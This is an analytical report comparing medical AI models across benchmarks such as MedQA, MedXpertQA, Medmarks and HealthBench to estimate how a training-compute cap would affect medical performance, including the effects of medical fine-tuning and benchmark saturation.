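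Newer methods have reduced errors about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM-5 took nearly the same compute to train, but GLM-5, released 19 months later, makes 62 percent fewer errors. Kimi K2.5 performs as well as GLM-5 with slightly less compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, gpt-oss-20b, released 13 months after Llama 3.1 8B, makes less than half as many errors and took less than half the compute to train.

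Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model that Alibaba released in 2025, used about as much training compute as Meditron-70B. It has 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, so 6ND gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as for Meditron-70B. Qwen3 VL 4B was also trained on some images, but this would take it past 10^24 FLOP only if it exceeded 5 trillion tokens. It scored 76.8 percent in Google's test, answering once, while Meditron-70B scored 67.8 percent with a single attempt at reasoning. Two years of better methods therefore removed more than a quarter of the errors, even though the newer model was one-seventeenth the size and had no medical specialisation.

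The longest comparison is between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4 was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 81.4 percent in March 2023. In August 2025, gpt-oss-20b reached a similar score with about one-seventieth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given MedQA score fell almost sixfold a year, compared with the threefold yearly decline that MIRI cites. However, the two scores come from different tests, and gpt-oss-20b uses more compute when answering.

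Some of this progress might not continue under a cap, because part of it may come from distillation. MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing frontier models available as teachers, but nobody could train better ones.

Grok-3 is the clearest example of high training compute without a high score. It used about 70 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 70B and scored slightly lower, probably because it answered without extended reasoning. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.9 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, which was made by training V3 to reason, scored 90.8 percent.

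### Why points mislead near the top

By Google's figures, MedGemma 27B scores 5.6 points lower than o3 on MedQA and makes nearly twice as many mistakes. It gets 12.3 percent of the 1,273 test questions wrong (about 157), while o3, which used more training compute, gets 6.7 percent wrong (about 85).

Error rates include questions for which the official answer is wrong. If 3 percent of MedQA's official answers were wrong and both models lost a mark on each of them, the real error rates would be 9.3 percent for MedGemma 27B and 3.7 percent for o3, so MedGemma 27B would make two and a half times as many mistakes. When scores are near the maximum, nobody can tell how large the gap is without checking the answer key.

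Some older tests probably have many errors in their answer keys. MMLU, a general exam benchmark, has sections on medical genetics and virology. In Google's tests, o3 answered every genetics question correctly but only 56 percent of the virology questions. No model exceeded 60 percent on virology, and MedGemma 4B scored just three points below o3. Bad questions are a more plausible explanation than a gap in virology knowledge common to all the models.

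The top ten models on the Vals AI leaderboard are within 0.64 points of one another, or about 13 of the 2,000 questions. The margin of error at that level is about 0.8 points either way. In April 2026, o1, a model from 2024, was still first, ahead of models that beat it easily on harder tests. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page also marks its 1,000-question version as saturated.

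Harder questions can widen the gap between such models again. *GlobalDentBench* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on dentistry. The models averaged 81 percent on multiple-choice exam questions, 65 percent on short answers and 22 percent on questions from published case reports. The case-report questions used harder material as well as a different format, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone. Averaged over the three kinds of question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.3 percent and GLM-5 scored 56.4 percent, a gap of 6.9 points. The same two models are only 2.1 points apart on the Vals AI leaderboard.

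### A harder exam

Even the strongest models tested still score well below 100 percent on MedXpertQA, and Google did not use any of its questions to train MedGemma. On the text questions, MedGemma 4B scored 14.2 percent, MedGemma 27B 25.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.1 and o3 54.6. These models rank in the same order on MedQA, but the gaps between their scores are very different.

One way to compare scores on the two exams is to adjust them for guessing. If a model scores *s* and guessing scores *g*, the model achieves (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) of the possible improvement over guessing. On MedQA, this share is 84 percent for MedGemma 27B and 91 percent for o3. On MedXpertQA, the harder exam, the shares are 17 and 50 percent. MedGemma 27B therefore achieves about nine-tenths of o3's improvement over guessing on MedQA and about a third of it on MedXpertQA.

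A very hard test can also hide the benefit of compute, because small models all score close to chance. Gemma 3 27B used about 24 times the compute of Gemma 3 4B and scored 4 points higher on MedXpertQA (15.7 percent versus 11.6 percent), compared with 24 points higher on MedQA. MedXpertQA is better suited to comparing frontier models with strong open ones than to comparing small models with each other.

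Frontier models have improved quickly since o3. In Google's 2026 report, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 67.7 percent and MedGemma 27B 21.8 percent on the same set of tests.

Gemini 3 Pro's 78.2 percent remains the best text score here, and later results are lower. In *Sage-Med* (2026), a November report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, GPT-6.2-Sol scored 61.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.4. The report's score for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37.4, is close to the 36.2 Google reported, so the questions and marking were probably similar. GPT-6.2-Sol, a late-2026 OpenAI model, may have scored below Gemini 3 Flash because the models reasoned for different lengths of time.

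The Shanghai laboratory's own medical model, Sage-Med-Preview, scored 31.1 percent, which is higher than MedGemma 27B's score but only about half of GPT-6.2-Sol's in the same evaluation. MedGemma 27B took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sage-Med-Preview very likely took less than 10^24 FLOP, because it uses 3 billion parameters for each token and would have needed more than 55 trillion training tokens to exceed that level.

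Models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP may be much closer to the frontier. On LLM Stats' *MedXpertQA* leaderboard, which collects scores for nine models, Meta's Muse Spark has 78.4 percent, followed by two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 67.3 and Qwen3.5-27B at 62.4. These scores may be for text questions, image questions or both, so they do not belong in the table above. In any of these cases, Qwen3.5-27B appears to have passed Google's best model of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 43.1 on the text questions and 58.9 on the image questions in Google's test. A 10^25 cap would probably allow Qwen3.5-27B, because Alibaba would have had to train it on more than 60 trillion tokens to exceed that amount of compute.

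### Medmarks: 30 tests and 61 models

Scores on a single exam depend heavily on its question style, so a broad set of tests is a useful check. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 openly available medical benchmarks. They ran some models at several reasoning settings or numerical precisions, for a total of 71 configurations. A program can check the answers in 17 of the benchmarks, such as those with multiple-choice questions or medical calculations. The other 13 are open-ended, and language models grade most of them. The paper's text mentions 19 checkable benchmarks, but its full list has 17, which matches the total of 30.

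The benchmarks use different scales, so Medmarks compares models by win rate instead of averaging their scores. On each benchmark, a model gets 1 point for every rival it beats and 0.5 for every tie, and its win rate is the total divided by the number of rivals. A configuration that beat 42 of its 70 rivals and tied with 2 would get 43/70, or 0.61.

The overall win rate is a weighted average in which each benchmark counts in proportion to the logarithm of its number of questions:

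overall win rate = Σ log(N_d) × W_d / Σ log(N_d)

N_d is the number of questions in benchmark *d*, and W_d is the model's win rate on it. The logarithm keeps large benchmarks from dominating. HEAD-QA, a collection of Spanish professional exams, has 12,800 questions and M-ARC, a set of unusual clinical problems, has 100, but HEAD-QA gets only about twice the weight. A model with a win rate of 0.8 on HEAD-QA and 0.5 on M-ARC would have a weighted average of 0.70 over the two.

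Average win rates on the checkable benchmarks rise with model size:

| Size class | Total parameters | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | under 7 billion | 0.373 |
| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 0.502 |
| Large | over 40 billion, on one eight-chip machine | 0.546 |
| API (mostly frontier models) | unpublished | 0.645 |

These averages differ slightly from the paper's full ranking, in which the five API models average 0.637. Figures for single models differ too. AntAngelMed, a Chinese medical model, has a win rate of 0.489 in one table but 0.552 in the full ranking and the text. The individual win rates below come from the full ranking.

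The rates are also closer together than the formula suggests. Ten of the 71 configurations are tiny models, which would average about 0.06 if they lost to every larger model. Their average of 0.373 is hard to reconcile with Warner and colleagues' finding that larger models usually win. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the gaps between their rates.

Model size is also a poor stand-in for training compute. Qwen3 4B Thinking is in the smallest size class, but its training used about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 8B's. Its win rate is 0.489, compared with 0.397 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also beats Gemma 3 27B, which has a win rate of 0.461 and used nearly three times as much training compute.

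The twelve best configurations on the checkable benchmarks were these:

| Rank | Model | Win rate | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.663 | presumably above 10^25 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 0.640 | presumably above 10^25 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 0.634 | presumably above 10^25 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 | presumably above 10^25 |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | presumably above 10^25 |
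| 6 | GLM-4.7 | 0.620 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 7 | Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | 0.603 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 8 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 9 | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B Thinking | 0.589 | under 10^24 |
| 10 | MiniMax M2.1 | 0.588 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 11 | gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 0.587 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 12 | gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 0.577 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 |

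GLM-4.7 is a smaller predecessor of GLM-5, which took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. MiniMax M2.1 appears to use about 10 billion parameters per token, like the earlier M2. Its training would pass 10^24 FLOP after 17 trillion tokens and 10^25 FLOP after 167 trillion.

A 10^25 FLOP cap would exclude the first five models listed and leave all the others. GLM-4.7 would then have the highest score, almost equal to GPT-5.2's. A 10^24 cap would leave only Qwen3 Next from the list, but it does about as well as gpt-oss-120b with around a tenth of the compute, so the lower cap would reduce the top score less than one might expect from the number of models it excludes. The Instruct version of Qwen3 Next, which answers without extended reasoning, scores 0.569, and the next best model under 10^24 is Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, at about 0.56. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b scores 0.536, the same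 as Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained with roughly 20 times the compute.

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, with the models averaging 78 percent on MedQA, 66 on MedMCQA and 24 on MedXpertQA. The gap between large and tiny models is widest on tests that large models can pass and tiny ones can't. Large models average 95 percent and tiny ones 41 on an easy set of questions about medical billing codes, compared with about 29 and 15 on MedXpertQA. Warner and colleagues conclude that size brings diminishing returns on the hardest questions. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2 percent on MedXpertQA in Google's test, which suggests that most of the models were too weak for the exam.

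### Leaked questions and the order of answers

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions may be in models' pretraining data. A model could then recall an answer without working it out. Google says in the *MedGemma Technical Report* that newer models tend to do better on older benchmarks, which could mean real progress or leaked test questions. If larger models memorise more of their training text, leakage would exaggerate the benefit of compute.

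Developers are allowed to train on the roughly 10,000 official practice questions in MedQA, which makes a model familiar with the style of the exam without showing it the test questions. Google used 9,275 of the MedQA practice questions to train MedGemma, along with 182,806 from MedMCQA.

MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, but the Vals AI leaderboard used 2,000, so at least 727 must come from outside the test set. Developers could legitimately have trained models on those questions. This may be one reason why o3 scored 96.1 percent on the Vals AI leaderboard and 93.3 percent in Google's test. The problem affects comparisons between Llama 3.1 models, which Meta probably trained on much the same data, less than comparisons between years, because newer models have had more chances to see the questions.

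Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the main pattern, because the models that lead on MedQA also lead on the newer MedXpertQA. But MedXpertQA has been public since early 2025, so leakage could account for part of the jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43.1 percent to Gemini 3 Pro's 78.2 percent. Measuring how much would require new or private questions.

The order of the answer options also affects scores. Warner and colleagues ran most of the multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the original order and twice with the options shuffled. A model that can identify the correct answers should score the same each time. Smaller models generally varied more, but Grok 4's best and worst scores on M-ARC were also 11 points apart. When the researchers repeated the test without shuffling, the gap fell to 2 points for Grok 4, from 5 to 3 for GPT-5.1, and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

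Medbullets, a set of exam-style clinical questions, comes in a version with four options and another that adds a fifth, wrong option to each question. The extra option would lower the score of a model that guessed every answer from 25 to 20 percent, but wouldn't affect a model that knew every answer. Warner and colleagues found larger drops among smaller and less accurate models. Part of large models' advantage on these exams is therefore that wrong options distract them less.

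Models can also lose marks for formatting. Vals AI gives Cohere's Command R+ a score of 2.65 percent, far below chance, and reports that the model often failed to give its answer in the required format. Warner and colleagues saw the same problem most often in small models and medically tuned ones, and wrote a marking program that accepts a correct answer in several formats. Tests with stricter marking may underestimate the ability of small medical models, and so exaggerate how much a compute cap would lower scores.

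## How much does medical training add to a general model?

Medical training usually raises a model's exam scores, but starting from a better general model often raises them more. The cleanest way to measure the effect of medical training is to compare a medical model with its base model, using the same questions, prompts and amount of compute at answer time. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

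### Three recipes

Hernández Cano and colleagues built Meditron by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on medical text to add medical knowledge. They used 40.7 billion tokens of full research papers, 5.5 billion of abstracts and 107 million of clinical guidelines. They also mixed in 420 million tokens of general text, about 1 percent of the total. This general text, called replay, protects against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new material. The team then fine-tuned the model separately for each exam on that exam's practice questions, to teach it how to use its knowledge in an answer.

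The team gave Llama 2 70B the same fine-tuning as Meditron, which isolates the effect of medical pretraining. Before fine-tuning, with five sample questions in the prompt, medical pretraining raised the MedQA score from 58.4 to 59.8 percent. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored 61.3 percent and Meditron 65.4. When both models reasoned through each question five times and took the majority answer, the scores were 63.8 and 70.2. Meditron's best score is 11.8 points above plain Llama 2's, but fine-tuning and voting raised Llama 2's score by 5.4 points without medical pretraining. With voting, medical pretraining added an average of 2.8 points across all the team's exams. Before fine-tuning, the largest gain was 7 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, and such abstracts were part of the training text.

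OpenBioLLM's developer worked on behaviour more than knowledge. According to Saama AI Labs' *Advancing Open-source Large Language Models in the Medical & Healthcare Domain*, the company started from the Instruct version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Saama used instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of medical requests with good responses. It also used direct preference optimisation, which works on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the training program reduces this loss:

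loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁ / r₁) − ln(p₂ / r₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities given to the same answers by a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move away from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on this loss mainly changes which of its possible answers the model gives and teaches it few new facts.

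Saama needed only eight chips because it froze Llama 3's parameters in compressed form and trained small additional matrices, a method called QLoRA. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, this means training 2.1 million numbers instead of 67 million. Saama has promised a paper and a sample of the training data, but its model card includes neither. The card's table of scores also omits Llama 3 Instruct, so OpenBioLLM-70B's 78.2 percent on MedQA doesn't show how much the tuning added.

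Google used a stronger model to help train MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, a large teacher model answered questions from seven medical datasets and wrote new ones, using five real questions as examples each time. MedGemma learned from the teacher's answers and token probabilities, much as Gemma 3 had in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then made MedGemma more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned rewards. Google describes post-training as bringing out knowledge a model already has from pretraining. Before post-training, Google gave the 4B version extra pretraining on medical images paired with text such as captions and reports, but added no text-only medical data at that stage.

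### The doubts of 2024

Early comparisons suggested that medical developers were tuning the wrong base models. *Evaluating the Medical Knowledge of Open LLMs*, which Abraham and Adams wrote for the research group MedARC in January 2024, compared 22 models on nine multiple-choice tests. Two newer general models, Yi-34B and Qwen-72B, beat Meditron-70B. Training Yi-34B on about 3 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Meditron's total. Across the models, scores on a general leaderboard accounted for 88 percent of the variation in medical scores.

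Meditron started from Llama 2, which was already weak for its size. Abraham and Adams expected better results from tuning a model such as Qwen-72B, and did not conclude that medical training was useless. Two of their five checks for leaked test questions also flagged Yi-34B, although the evidence was inconclusive.

A second study directly compared medical models with their general counterparts. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, chose material that the medical models had probably not seen in training. It included 347 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). The results for OpenBioLLM were as follows:

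| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases (%) | 64.3 | 30.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| JAMA cases (%) | 57.1 | 17.9 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| Questions about long patient records (%) | 68.3 | 37.6 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Recognising that a record lacks the answer (%) | 56.3 | 1.6 | 91.7 | 62.9 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes, exact match (F1, out of 100) | 4.0 | 0.8 | 19.7 | 7.4 |

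The two 70B models did equally well on the cases, with OpenBioLLM answering two more JAMA questions correctly and two fewer NEJM questions. But OpenBioLLM was much worse at assigning codes and at recognising when a record did not contain the answer, so the tuning seems to have damaged abilities that medical exams don't measure.

OpenBioLLM-8B scored lower on the JAMA cases than random guessing would with four or five options. A model that only lacked medical knowledge should do no worse than chance, so part of the drop probably comes from failing to follow the question format. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the medical models had lost general skills or overfitted to popular exams.

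The study also has results that favour medical training. Med42-70B, a medical model based on Llama 2 70B, scored 56.5 percent on the NEJM cases, compared with 43.5 percent for Meta's chat version of the same model. Some of the medical models' worst results came from unfair comparisons. Meditron-7B scored only 4.9 percent on the NEJM cases, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with Meta's chat model. Meditron-7B's developers had released it without chat training.

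### Later pairs of medical and general models

Google's results for MedGemma are much more favourable. On MedQA, MedGemma 4B scored 64.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for the general Gemma 3 4B. MedGemma 27B scored 87.7 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. But MedGemma 27B used extra computing at answer time and Gemma 3 27B apparently did not, so we can't tell how much of the 12.8-point gain came from medical training.

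Google had also trained MedGemma on MedQA's practice questions. On MedXpertQA, the harder exam that Google kept out of training, the score rose from 11.6 to 14.2 percent at 4B and from 15.7 to 25.7 at 27B. So some of the improvement extends beyond familiar exams, especially in the larger model. Medical training also reduced general ability, as scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, fell from 43.6 to 39.1 percent at 4B and from 67.5 to 60.2 at 27B.

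Medmarks provides an independent check. Warner and colleagues compared six recent medical models with general counterparts on its checkable benchmarks:

| General model | Medical model | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
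| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The MedGemma models improved on most of the benchmarks, so training on a few exams cannot explain the whole gain. The evidence for AntAngelMed is weaker because the paper's figures conflict. In the lower set, AntAngelMed scores 0.489, barely above Ling Flash's 0.487.

Baichuan-M2's gain is hard to interpret because Baichuan trained the model to reason at length before answering, while the version of Qwen2.5 in the comparison answers directly. Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, a newer general model that also reasons, is a fairer comparison. Its win rate was 0.559, slightly above Baichuan-M2's, with about a fifth of the training compute.

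Baichuan-M3 performed slightly worse than Qwen3 235B, a general model that also reasons. However, Qwen3 235B generated many more reasoning tokens, which made it noticeably more expensive to run. Medical training may therefore have helped M3 reach almost the same result with less test-time compute.

Both Baichuan models did better than their Qwen3 counterparts on the open-ended tasks. M2 had a win rate of 0.476, against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, and M3 had 0.568, against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B. Medical post-training can apparently improve the answers a model writes without improving its exam results.

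### From exams to hospital decisions

Exam gains do not always carry over to decisions about real patients. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) surveyed training methods and tested 13 small medical models against their base models. They used eight sets of exam-style questions and MR-Bench, a new test they built from 1,000 real hospital admissions. In one MR-Bench task, the model sees a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, and chooses the missing medication. Some of the wrong options would interact dangerously with the right one. In the other, it chooses which procedures the patient should have. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be correct.

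The table shows average scores for five of the medical models and two untuned general ones:

| Base model | Medical model | Exams, base (%) | Exams, medical (%) | MR-Bench, base (%) | MR-Bench, medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 44.0 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | m1-7B | 54.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.6 | 58.4 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
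| Llama 3.1 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 51.5 | 57.8 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedS³-8B | 51.5 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | – | 62.5 | – | 43.0 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 66.0 | – | 43.6 | – |

Some models improved on the exams after medical training but got worse on MR-Bench. MedGemma 4B gained 7.6 points on the exams and lost 10.2 on MR-Bench, and m1 also scored lower on MR-Bench. Ren and colleagues suspect that training data drawn from exams or written by other models does not reflect the complexity of hospital records. However, all nine medical models based on Llama improved on both, with relative gains of 23 to 52 percent on MR-Bench.

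The two HuatuoGPT-o1 models suggest that the results differ because of the base model. The same method added 8.8 points on MR-Bench to Llama but only 0.6 to Qwen2.5. The two base models took similar amounts of training compute, about 7 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but Qwen2.5 was already much better at the test. Even without medical training, it beat six of the nine tuned Llama models. Choosing a good base model can therefore matter as much as medical tuning, without using more compute.

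Larger general models did much better than the small models on MR-Bench. GPT-5 scored 64.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 58.9 percent, about 15 points above the best small model. It builds on the same base as DeepSeek-R1 and very likely took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. These scores don't measure how often a model's decisions are safe, because MR-Bench treats the hospital's actual choice as correct, and another treatment may sometimes have been reasonable.

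### Clinical products against frontier models

Doctors mostly encounter medical AI through commercial products. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer clinical questions with the help of medical literature and reference material. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison of the two with general frontier models in *Nature Medicine*. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reported these results:

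| System | MedQA, 500 questions (%) | HealthBench, 500 tasks (out of 100) | Doctors' queries (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

For the last column, the researchers took 100 questions that doctors had put to NYU's own GPT system. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Their safety ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the systems. UpToDate declined to answer 19 percent of the questions, while the general models declined 1 to 3 percent.

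Some of the gaps on MedQA are small, with Claude answering only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The general models may also have seen the public test questions in training, an objection the study's peer reviewers raised, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). The doctors' queries avoid that problem, but they were questions doctors had already chosen to ask a general chatbot, which may favour general models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, told Spichak that such ratings also reward fluent, conversational answers.

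The products may have been at a further disadvantage. The team's preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), gives exactly the same MedQA scores for OpenEvidence and UpToDate as the published study. The team collected those answers in autumn 2025 and appears to have reused them, while replacing the general models with newer ones.

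OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by it. Spichak also describes a later preprint in which OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither result shows which system is better for patients.

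The study shows that a product sold for clinical use can trail a general model on these tests, but it can't show that medical training makes a model worse. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies have not disclosed their products' base models or training. A weaker base model, poor document retrieval or a policy of cautious answers could all explain the gap. Without knowing the base models, nobody can say how much compute was used to train the products either.

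### How far tuning can replace a larger base model

The Gemma models allow the most direct comparison between medical training and size. Gemma 3 27B used about 24 times as much training compute as Gemma 3 4B and scored 24.2 points higher on MedQA. Medical training raised the 4B model's MedQA score by 13.7 points, a little over half of that difference. It also closed about 40 percent of the gap between the two models' win rates on Medmarks, but it made the 4B model worse on MR-Bench.

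On MedQA, medical training removed 28 percent of the 4B model's errors, while a tenfold increase in compute removed about 39 percent in the Gemma 3 family. On that basis, the medical training was worth a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute, but it used a tiny fraction of the compute such an increase would require. This is a favourable case, because MedGemma was trained on MedQA questions and using a much larger teacher model, which a strict compute cap might have ruled out.

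On a logarithmic scale, a 4.6-fold gain would make up about two-thirds of a tenfold difference in compute and one-third of a hundredfold difference. Developers working under a 10^25 cap may gain less, because their strongest base models already do well on exams. Baichuan-M3, the medical model built on the strongest base in these comparisons, gained nothing on the checkable tests. Frontier developers could also give their own models medical training, which would restore some of the gap.

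A developer under a compute cap may gain more from using a newer base model than from adding medical training. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b has a Medmarks win rate of 0.536 without specialised medical training, compared with 0.502 for MedGemma 27B, and it took about an eighth as much compute to train.

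## How large is the gap when models answer patients and clinicians in their own words?

Exam questions include the right answer among the options, but patients and clinicians need a model that can write a useful reply without that help. On tests of this skill, the best models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP score close to many frontier models, while models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score well below them. These scores are less certain than exam scores because they also depend on how long the answers are and which model grades them.

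### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each one. There are 48,562 different criteria in total (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*), each worth between −10 and 10 points.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The physicians award 10 points for warning him that the combination can cause serious bleeding, 6 for suggesting paracetamol instead, 4 for listing signs of bleeding, 3 for asking about ulcers and kidney disease, and 2 for recommending exercises. They deduct 8 points for calling a normal dose of ibuprofen safe. A two-sentence reply that gives the warning and suggests paracetamol earns 16 of the 25 available points, or 0.64. A long reply that meets the other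 four positive criteria earns almost as much, 15 points or 0.60, even though it omits the warning, which is the most important fact. A reply that only calls ibuprofen safe scores −8/25, or −0.32.

HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations, giving each the same weight however many criteria it has. It raises a negative average to zero only after this step, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Two models with a final score of 0.0 may therefore differ a good deal.

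OpenAI also released two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria for important behaviour, validated by several physicians.

### OpenAI's open and closed models

OpenAI tested its two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on all three versions in August 2025. The table shows their scores out of 100 at the highest reasoning setting, alongside those of OpenAI's closed models.

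| Model | Estimated FLOP | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 3 × 10^23 | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 3 × 10^24 | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | unpublished | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o4-mini | unpublished | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o3 | presumably above 10^25 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | unpublished | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
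| GPT-5 thinking | presumably above 10^25 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

gpt-oss-120b took about ten times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss model and leads it by 15.1 points on the full test and 19.2 on Hard. The smaller model gets 74 percent of the larger one's score on the full test but only 36 percent on Hard. Reasoning time does not explain the difference, because even at its lowest reasoning setting gpt-oss-120b scores 53.0 on the full test, which is still higher than the smaller model's score.

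Whether the gap widens on hard cases depends on how we measure it. The larger model earns 26 percent of the points that the smaller one misses on the full test, and 22 percent of those it misses on Hard. Extra compute made a large difference to a low score on hard cases, but both models still miss most of the points there.

The gpt-oss-120b model scores only 2.2 points below o3 on the full test and 1.6 points below it on Hard. The gap on Hard may be noise. As OpenAI raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20b, its Hard score rose from 9.0 to 12.9 and then fell to 10.8, and there is no obvious reason why more reasoning should first help and then hurt.

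The gap looks much larger against GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month. GPT-5 with extended reasoning leads gpt-oss-120b by 9.6 points on the full test and 16.2 on Hard. On Consensus, gpt-oss-120b falls 10.1 points short of a perfect score, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5. The loss from a 10^25 FLOP cap in August 2025 was therefore negligible if o3 is taken as the frontier, but substantial if GPT-5 is.

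GPT-4o shows that training compute is a poor guide to how well an older model performs. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is more than a hundred times the figure for gpt-oss-20b, yet in OpenAI's results GPT-4o scored 10.5 points lower on the full test and got the lowest possible score on Hard. GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's compact models, had already outperformed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at one twenty-fifth of the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

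On Consensus, however, GPT-4o scored 6.1 points higher than gpt-oss-20b. It also did better on MedQA, although the two models answered different sets of questions. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, probably leads on the full HealthBench more because its answers are fuller than because it knows more medicine. A newer model trained under a 10^24 FLOP cap could beat GPT-4o's overall score and still miss more of what physicians agree matters.

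### Free-text answers in Medmarks

All the models in that comparison come from OpenAI, which also designed the test. The open-ended half of Medmarks covers several developers and more kinds of task, including patients' questions about medication and diagnoses from published cases. Warner and colleagues ran it on twelve models that had done well for their size on the checkable half:

| Model | Training compute | Win rate |
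|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | presumably above 10^25 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.1 | presumably above 10^25 | 0.624 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss-120b | probably 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.516 |
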